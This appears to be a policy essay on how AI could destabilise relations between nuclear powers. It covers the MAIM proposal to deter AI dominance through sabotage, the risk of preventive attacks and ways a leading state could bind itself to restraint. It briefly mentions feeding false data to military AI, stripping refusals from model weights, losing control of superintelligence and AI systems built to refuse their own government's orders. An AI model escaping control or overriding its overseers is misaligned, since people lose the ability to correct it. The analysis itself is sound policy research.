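If two states can each destroy the other, neither can easily threaten nuclear war over a border post. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the classic statement of what scholars call the stability–instability paradox. A stable nuclear balance may make smaller conflicts safer to start, because both sides expect them to stay small. This implies that subnuclear dominance would still affect the outcome of many disputes between states with secure nuclear forces.

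The usual example is the Kargil War. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back but did not cross the line itself. S. Paul Kapur, another political scientist, thinks the war shows nearly the reverse of the paradox. In his view, Pakistan, the weaker side, relied on the danger of nuclear war to stop India from using its larger army and to bring in outside powers. If both governments had been sure that the war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have had more to fear.

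The statistical evidence is divided too. Rauchhaus's results fit the stability-instability paradox, but Bell and Miller challenged them. Too few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons to settle the matter.

A state might respond to an opponent's subnuclear dominance by deliberately making nuclear escalation more likely, as Kapur's argument implies. NATO did this during the Cold War by placing short-range nuclear weapons near the border in Europe because it feared the larger Soviet army. Pakistan later developed a short-range nuclear missile for use against an Indian invasion. A rival that expected to lose every conventional battle to AI-enabled forces might likewise threaten nuclear use earlier and give its field commanders more authority. Dominance would then be less useful than it seemed, and the risk of nuclear war would be higher.

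The Atlantic Council concludes that military AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more. When participants in its workshop considered a hypothetical attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare and judged a nuclear response unacceptable. But they were choosing for NATO, which has strong conventional forces, and a government facing defeat might choose differently.

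### How far apart the models are

The best public measures compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The difference roughly indicates the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest closed models are American and most of the leading open ones are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also published estimates for both models, in CAISI (2026) and CAISI's *Assessment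 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models, overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
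| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own figures put its model about two months behind, while CAISI, which included private tests, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both give models only simple tools, although companies train them to work with better ones.

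A model can also score higher on average and still lack a particular ability. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the Chrome flaws but never achieved full control, which the best American models did about half the time. Full control may matter more to an attacker than all the earlier steps.

Reports from late 2026 give conflicting signs of whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind the best American one on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a small difference in scores can conceal a large one in ability if both models score near the maximum. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall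 behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies were doing more to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

These figures exclude models that companies or governments keep secret. A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would lack advances that take five years at today's pace. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough and finding that nobody had a clear answer.

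### From a model to an army

Suppose the leader takes four years to turn a new AI model into working weapons and trained units, and a rival gets an equally good model six months after the leader does. If the rival needs only two years to turn its model into weapons and units, it will field them 18 months before the leader. If it needs five years, it will field them 18 months after the leader.

How long this takes depends on more than the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a military revolution requires new technology, new weapons systems, new ways of fighting and changes in organisation. China had modern warships in 1895 and still lost to Japan, partly because it lacked a unified command. Buying and testing equipment can also take years, and officers have to learn when to trust the software.

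A state with more chips can have an advantage even over a state with the same AI model, because it can run more copies. An intelligence service with ten times as many chips can examine ten times as many images, or spend ten times as long on each. A small state that downloads a Chinese model for free may therefore get good advice about building drones but lack the chips to monitor a whole ocean.

Stealing or distilling a trained model could erase an AI lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. Stolen submarine plans are of little use without a shipyard, but a trained model is a computer file, and a thief with enough chips can use it as soon as the copy is complete. Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's outputs, is slower and less exact but does not require a break-in. In either case, the rival would still have to buy drones and train soldiers.

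A state that is behind can also try to defeat the leader's AI instead of matching it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare for being behind by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to a rival's AI-enabled forces. The Atlantic Council lists ways to attack a military AI system, including feeding it false training data, blinding its sensors and cutting its communications. An army that depends on AI has more to lose from such attacks, and RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that they could undermine stability between major powers. If a targeting system failed during a crisis, its owner might not be able to tell whether the cause was an attack or a software fault.

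## The proposal to deter an AI lead by threatening sabotage

A state that is falling behind in AI could attack the project that would produce its rival's new weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this possibility as the basis for a deterrence strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

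The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. This is deterrence by denial, and carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack.

MAIM may also require compellence. American and Chinese companies are already building more capable AI, so a rival state might have to make them stop rather than discourage them from starting. The rival would need to specify how much the companies had to give up, and convince the other government that it would not use the pause to take the lead itself.

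### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its makers could control it. The makers might use it to dominate everyone else, or they might lose control of it, and the AI itself might then threaten everyone's survival. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that Russia would not rely on American assurances.

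The proposal's clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. AI that only assists human researchers would not count. Today's leads in AI are only months long, but a state that fully automated its research might turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

The response would begin with espionage, which governments conduct anyway. A state could then covertly spoil training runs, the long computations that produce a model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, and then with missiles or drones. Threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top of this escalation ladder. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

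Several measures are meant to keep the threat credible and limited. Governments would explain the escalation ladder in advance and discuss which projects they would not tolerate. They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. Companies would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. Inspections and checks on the location of advanced chips would help governments avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services.

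Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, most AI companies have poor security, and the best chips depend on fragile supply chains. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow a company down. They intend the arrangement to hold off dangerous projects only for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint.

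In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that MAIM mixes a prediction about what states will do with a recommendation about what they should do. The distinction affects how much weight objections to MAIM deserve. If states would attack threatening AI projects anyway, many of MAIM's dangers come from the race itself, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, and rules for sabotage might reduce them. But if states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, the rules could encourage attacks nobody had planned.

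### Seeing how close a rival is

A government can count a rival's data centres and estimate its chip supply, but these figures are unreliable guides to the rival's progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than American companies had on comparable models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

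Mistaking harmless activity for a bid for dominance could start a needless conflict. A country that stockpiles chips might be preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. If intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one, about two alarms in three would be false.

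Uncertainty can also make an attack more likely. If a government thinks its rival is about to attack because the rival wrongly believes a breakthrough is near, it has a reason to attack first. Spying to check on a project may look like spying to steal it, and each side may spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, spying is likely to be easier for China for now, since American companies guard their secrets badly and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate.

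Inspections would help, but states have to agree to them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could not detect without the inspections. It might have to threaten something else the rival values, which would look like blackmail.

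Hendrycks and Khoja reply that voluntary inspections are even less likely, because governments rarely accept intrusive checks without a strong reason. Espionage already gives states some view of each other's projects, so threats would not depend entirely on inspections for information. But states would have the least information when they made the first threats, which would have to be convincing enough to bring about the inspections.

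### Where to draw the line

MIRI thinks a ban on fully automated AI research would come too late. Some people expect such research to produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Nobody has observed the process, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

A government could also approach the line in small steps. If AI did 60 per cent of a company's research last year and does 70 per cent this year, it is unclear when a rival should attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, because AI engineering relies so much on AI coding agents. Drawing the line earlier would be difficult because AI skills tend to improve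 together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can often make it more capable after training ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but say deterrence does not need an exact one. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could likewise begin with an ambiguous threshold and clarify it through talks, or through mild sabotage that signalled serious concern.

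The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because a blackout is obvious, while a company could automate its research without any outward sign. The absence of such a cyberattack is also weak evidence that the threat works, since rivals may have had little reason to launch one in peacetime.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor chip factories and data centres more easily than a model's abilities. But states would have to delay many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones.

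### How long sabotage would delay a project

Developers watch a model's performance closely while they train it. If someone corrupts the process, the developers can return to the last good version and lose only the work done since. Destroying equipment by cyberattack is possible but hard to do thoroughly. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and organisations, and an operator who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

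*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) was among the first critiques of MAIM. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sums up their objection to the threat of physical attack, which is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or put new facilities underground.

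MIRI also draws on exercises in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments. The two sides regularly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed their AI projects but never stopped them. There were only a few exercises, and the results depended on what the organisers assumed about sabotage.

MAIM may only need to cause a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years, which would give governments time to negotiate. But a delay can also change who is ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, the saboteur gains a three-month lead. The former leader then has reason to sabotage in return, and to doubt that its rival ever wanted a balance.

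In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues doubt that the prospect of delay would deter anyone. A state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well keep trying. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the attempt costs 10. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the average gain from trying is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage alone deters it only if the chance of stopping the project is above 90 per cent.

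If the threat of sabotage is not enough to deter a state, a rival could also threaten punishment. If merely trying to gain an AI lead brought reprisals worth 20, the average gain of 10 would become a loss of 10. MIRI expects MAIM to need such punishment because the prize is so large and sabotage is so uncertain. Rivals would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. However, states may fear losing a huge investment more than these averages imply, which would make sabotage a better deterrent.

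Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its AI project. The state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose less alarming methods. They add that if it also refuses inspections and ignores milder sabotage, other governments will know that it has hostile intentions. That inference is too strong, because a company protecting its models from criminals would take many of the same precautions as one preparing a bid for dominance.

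### Whether the leader would hit back

The victim of sabotage might be able to deter it by threatening to retaliate. China could not be sure that the United States would treat a devastating cyberattack as a limited one, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that preference by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress.

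Retaliation is also more likely if the victim sees the attack as illegitimate. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand what superintelligence could do. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

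Secret sabotage might avoid retaliation altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project's owner even if the owner doesn't know who would carry it out. But secrecy makes the escalation ladder harder to use, because a victim whose training run fails mysteriously may blame its own engineers and miss the warning.

The most dangerous period could come just before a project succeeds. According to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to prevent the attack. The state would therefore have a strong reason to hurry, and its rivals would have a strong reason to strike early. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

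Both camps appeal to the Cold War, but they disagree about whether AI projects should be vulnerable to attack. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He wants states to disperse and protect their AI systems, and to promise not to attack each other's. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, in a strategy they call "AGI Rideout" that does not try to slow AI down. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable, much as cities did during the Cold War while nuclear forces were protected.

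Threatening sabotage to deter an AI lead makes more sense while data centres mainly serve research and business. Once armed forces also depend on them to find targets and direct drones, any exposed data centre becomes a tempting target at the start of a war, as the American fleet at Pearl Harbor was in 1941. But if both sides protect their data centres well enough, neither can stop the other's bid for dominance by sabotage.

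Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison is less encouraging than they intend. The strikes of June 2025 left outsiders unsure where Iran's enriched uranium was, and another war followed within nine months. A trained model is even easier to copy and hide than uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### The chance of a preventive attack

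The deterrent could fail because states carry out the threat too readily or because they never carry it out. Which failure is more likely depends on how much a government expects to lose if the rival project succeeds, how sure it is of this, whether an attack would work, and how the other side would respond.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it and 200 in a nuclear war. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that the rival's project will lead to domination. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. Attacking reduces the expected loss from domination by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 but adds an expected loss of 20 from nuclear war, so the government waits. If its estimate of the chance of domination rises to 60 per cent, the reduction rises to 30 and it attacks. If, at that same estimate, an attack had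 only a 25 per cent chance of stopping the project, the reduction would be 15 and the government would wait.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, leaders will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They may also doubt that an attack would do enough damage. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

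But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. China could slow American AI development by blockading the island without striking the United States, though the blockade might well lead to war between the two countries.

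Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a greater risk. They argue that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence must believe it would bring military dominance, though they do not make that claim themselves. If those people are right, and if governments are rational and well informed, China and Russia should regard an American project as a threat to their survival and would have good reason to attack it before it succeeds. American advocates have given them grounds for alarm. For example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

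According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The huge resources required would probably make secrecy impossible. Rivals who thought they could win would have to be close behind, so the leader could not count on winning the race. The remaining possibility, that rivals did not understand the stakes, contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.

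The argument works well against anyone who expects both a decisive American victory and a passive China. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because leaders may not hold the beliefs it depends on. Katzke and Futerman also recognise that full nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as American dominance. They think a rival might therefore try a cyberattack or a conventional strike and hope that the fighting stayed limited. That hope makes an attack more tempting, but the fighting could easily escalate.

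In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and use it to assess three ways AI might lead to one. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

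This is plausible because a state that already has advanced AI knows what the AI can do, whereas a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. The monopolist may also have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation. Schub's finding that very dominant states are quicker to attack over small shifts in power is consistent with this. However, the monopolist would still have to consider a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate.

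Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about states with weak AI programmes. If Russia lost hope of disrupting American projects or stealing the best models, it might prefer an outright preventive war. Theft offers such states a less dangerous way to keep up, so companies that secure their models against it could increase the pressure for an attack.

China's likely behaviour depends on how large a gap its leaders expect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good, China would have little reason to risk war. Mazarr expects gradual progress, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts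 also see the competition as gradual. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, though it might start if it became convinced that the United States was.

Governments that expect little from superintelligence are less likely to attack today, but their low expectations could make a later crisis worse. A government that had dismissed the danger for years might change its mind only when a rival's AI began to improve very quickly, and it would then have little time to check the evidence or negotiate.

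### How this differs from 1945–1949

During the American atomic monopoly, the leading state was tempted to attack. Under MAIM, the state falling behind is tempted instead, and its position is closer to Japan's in 1941. Burdette and Demelash consider it more likely that a leader would fight to keep its monopoly, which is closer to the American position after 1945.

Before the first Soviet test, the United States could also have attacked without risking nuclear retaliation. Today both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on American data centres could escalate to nuclear war. But China's weapons would also make it dangerous for the United States to respond by invading China or trying to overthrow its government. Each side might expect the other to be too cautious to escalate after a limited attack, as Pakistan may have expected of India at Kargil.

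American officials in 1947 knew from Hiroshima what a Soviet bomb could do, and were uncertain mainly about when the Soviet Union would have one and where it was making the material. Satellites can find the largest data centres today, but no government has seen superintelligence or knows what military advantage it would bring.

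## Proposals for a leading state to bind itself

The danger of a preventive attack on an AI project depends partly on what rivals expect the winner to do. A leading state could therefore try to convince them that it would not threaten their survival, even if it became strong enough to do so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might do this. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to end another country's independence, and restraint as credibly giving up that option. A restrained United States could still compete with China and defend its allies.

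Patell and Guest argue that anything that makes war with a strong rival less likely is in the United States' own interest, because such a war would do it great harm even if it won. This is their reply to Americans who would call the proposal a concession to an adversary. They focus on the government, even though private companies are building the AI, because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

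### Why rivals would doubt the promise

A leading state that promises restraint faces a commitment problem, because it makes the promise while its rivals can still fight and has to keep it when they no longer can. Patell and Guest see two obstacles.

One difficulty with such proposals has been called the power shift problem. A cost that is large for a state today may be small compared with what it could gain once it is much stronger. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 1 per cent of its current yearly income if it broke its word. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, that sum would be only 0.1 per cent of its yearly income. A government's good behaviour today is also a poor guide to how it will act later, because it may stop needing allies or fearing retaliation.

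The other obstacle is the type shift problem, which arises because leaders and their aims change. One American president signed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and the next abandoned it. Even the same leaders might want more once they had the power to take it.

Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can accept. If domination would cost the rival 100 and a preventive war would cost it 20, it should wait as long as it sees no more than a 20 per cent chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive. If the war might become nuclear and would cost it 80, it should wait at any chance up to 80 per cent. Reassurance therefore does not have to be perfect, and states that could destroy each other need less of it. (The calculation assumes that an attack would certainly stop the leader. If it might fail, the rival has even more reason to wait.)

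### What each kind of cost can prove

A costly signal is an expensive action that either reveals a state's intentions or changes what it will want to do later. In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The rival can attack before the leader gains its advantage, and will unless it receives a convincing signal.

Suppose war would cost the leader 20. Breaking the promise later would bring an aggressive leader 50 and a restrained leader nothing. The leader then ends up with the following:

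| What the leader does | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, and the rival attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Pays a sunk cost of 10 and keeps its promise | −10 | −10 |
| Pays a sunk cost of 10 and breaks its promise | −10 | 40 |
| Makes a refundable deposit and keeps its promise | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a deposit of 40 and breaks its promise | −40 | 10 |
| Makes a deposit of 60 and breaks its promise | −60 | −10 |

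A state ties its hands if it arranges to suffer a loss only when it breaks its word. The usual method is a public promise, which puts the state's reputation at risk. The damage to its reputation would have to be at least 50 to restrain the aggressive leader in the example.

Patell and Guest doubt that a public promise would be enough to bind the United States. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might not need their cooperation. American leaders would still have some reason to keep the promise, since they might prefer being admired to ruling as tyrants.

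A sunk cost is one that the leader pays at once and cannot recover, whatever it does next. A restrained leader will pay 10 to avoid a war that would cost it 20. An aggressive leader has more reason to pay, because doing so also gives it the chance to gain 50 later. Raising the cost does not help distinguish the two. The restrained leader would pay up to 20 and the aggressive one up to 70, so any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

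Spending money up front, a sunk cost, can make a threat more credible, because a less determined state would not think the prize worth the money. It can work less well for a promise of restraint, because the state with the worst intentions gains the most from being believed and so has the most reason to spend.

Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later. Like sunk costs, they do not depend on what the leading state does, and they fail for the same reason, since an aggressive leading state would accept them to avoid an early war.

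A reducible cost is one that the leader pays at the start but can recover by keeping its promise. For example, it could leave a deposit with a third party. The deposit deters an aggressive leader only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. If that gain is 50, a leader with a deposit of 60 would lose 10 overall by breaking the promise, while one with a deposit of 40 would still gain 10.

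Peaceful and aggressive leaders would usually both make such a deposit, so it does not reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader would refuse only if it feared losing an unused advantage more than it feared a war now. But the rival does not need to know the leader's intentions if the deposit is large enough to restrain either kind. The deposit would also restrain a leader that became aggressive later, unless that leader valued domination more than the deposit was large enough to deter. Changes in a state's aims are therefore most damaging to signals that only reveal what it wants today.

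### Chips as a deposit

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as a deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Money would make a poor deposit because an aggressive state could wait until it got the money back and attack the next day, and a sum that is large now might mean little to a country with advanced AI.

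This would let the United States use the deposit without ever taking it back. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state capable of overwhelming China might also be able to take the chips by force, though it would have to attack in two places at once. A host would also be hard to find, because it would have to be strong enough to resist American pressure and trustworthy enough not to seize the chips itself.

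Patell and Guest also consider an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The comparison is imperfect because the snapback could punish only Iran and did nothing to hold the United States to the agreement. An automatic penalty would be dangerous if an enemy could trigger it with false evidence.

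Patell and Guest recognise that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. They propose the arrangements for a future in which the danger of preventive war looks much greater.

### What the United States could do sooner

The government could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. It could stop exempting secret AI weapons programmes from normal reporting to Congress. Congress could also demand a larger role in decisions to attack, though it would have to write the law carefully. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over sooner and involve no soldiers.

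These measures would make an attack politically harder to order. Patell and Guest think several of them together might reassure rivals, though none would be enough alone. However, they all rely on American institutions continuing to restrain the president, so adding more of them would do little to reassure a rival that doubts this. New rules for AI weapons could also lead rivals to conclude that the United States was about to acquire them.

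### Taking the option away

If the leading state could make itself unable to trample its rivals, they would not have to judge its intentions. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The state might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate others, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even if its own government orders them to.

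Developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want an AI system to behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would be an easy way to signal intent but a weak guarantee. Users often find ways to make AI systems do what their developers have forbidden. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also easily remove its refusals. The United States would have to prove that it had not secretly changed the model after showing it to inspectors.

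Hidden projects are an even harder problem. Rivals would need to know that the AI systems they had inspected were safe and that no others existed. Ruling out hidden projects might require foreign inspectors to track large numbers of chips inside the United States. The inspections could also reveal how to build better AI, which would make American companies reluctant to accept them.

Research is a further difficulty, because an AI system that refused to design weapons might still help invent a better sensor, which the navy could use to find submarines. Preventing this would mean giving up much useful science.

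An AI system that would never help to subjugate another country might still help to build a successor that would. To prevent this, each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same limits. Nobody knows how to make AI systems do this reliably over many generations. A reliable method could make mistakes in an early system hard to correct, and a government could use it to make harmful principles permanent.

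Another proposal would restrict weapons instead of AI. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or rivals would fear the rest of it. Their sensors would also have to resist deception by the owner, who might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and by an enemy, who might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon that cannot operate over another country's territory would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location.

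### Limits inside the chips

Governments might rely less on a developer's word if AI chips could record and restrict their own use. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each powerful chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done and block forbidden uses.

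Rivals would first have to trust the processor. A country that designed it alone might leave a hidden way to bypass it. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it together, with each side justifying every choice. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and the chip would shut down if the two processors' outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compared the outputs.

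Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips in detail. Suppose they test one chip in 1,000 and always recognise an altered one. If a manufacturer altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but the chance would fall to about 1 per cent if it altered only ten. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret data centre than a small breach. Small breaches matter too, because a single altered chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

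Governments would have to register existing chips that lack the new processor and look for secret factories and stockpiles. The processors may still take several years to develop. Even if they worked perfectly, the chips could be used for permitted scientific research that later led to a weapon.

### How much proof rivals would need

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove to rivals who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A great deal of political effort, combined with technical breakthroughs, might be enough to convince them. Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical in the likelier case where rivals are unsure. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise of restraint would have to last only until then.

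American measures are more likely to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure that the United States will gain the advantage. To use the earlier numbers, suppose a rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of domination. The rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would use it. If American measures lower the expected chance of use to 30 per cent, the rival still attacks. But if the rival sees only a 60 per cent chance of the United States gaining the advantage, the same measures lower the overall chance of domination from 30 to 18 per cent, and the rival waits.

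Restraint could fail as the technology improves, because a rival would need more reassurance as it became more certain that the advantage was real. The United States would therefore do better to begin early, but at that stage its leaders might see little reason to give anything up. Rivals will also remember that Gaddafi disarmed and Western states later bombed Libya, though US restraint would require them to give up much less than Libya did.

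### Resilience or a balance of AI power

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies more on resilience than on promises. A state can make its own AI industry harder to disrupt without inspecting anyone else's computers. China could do the same, and it would have less reason to attack an American project if it expected to survive that project's success.

If only the leading state is resilient, its rivals may become more afraid, because a state that is hard to hurt has less to fear from starting a war. Weaker states may also be unable to afford enough protection. A rival's resilience and American restraint could complement each other, since a rival that could survive some American hostility would need less proof of American goodwill.

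Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any state from gaining such an advantage, using threats of sabotage to help keep rivals' AI capabilities in balance. Aarne and Petrie also discuss using hardware guarantees to preserve a balance of power. By Powell's reasoning, preserving a balance addresses the cause of the problem more directly, because a small shift in power requires only small concessions to keep the peace. But the United States would have to give up more, by slowing down, sharing its technology or accepting limits on what its chips could do. Under restraint, it could build the most powerful AI it was able to and would give up only one use of it.

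The two approaches overlap in practice. Patell and Guest point out that a state that had powerful AI but provably refrained from turning it into weapons could be said either to lack a decisive advantage or to be holding back from using one.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

So far, the United States and China have tried only diplomacy. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments promised another exchange, by November in the American statement and in November in the Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the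 channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, as the Greek site InfoCom noted.

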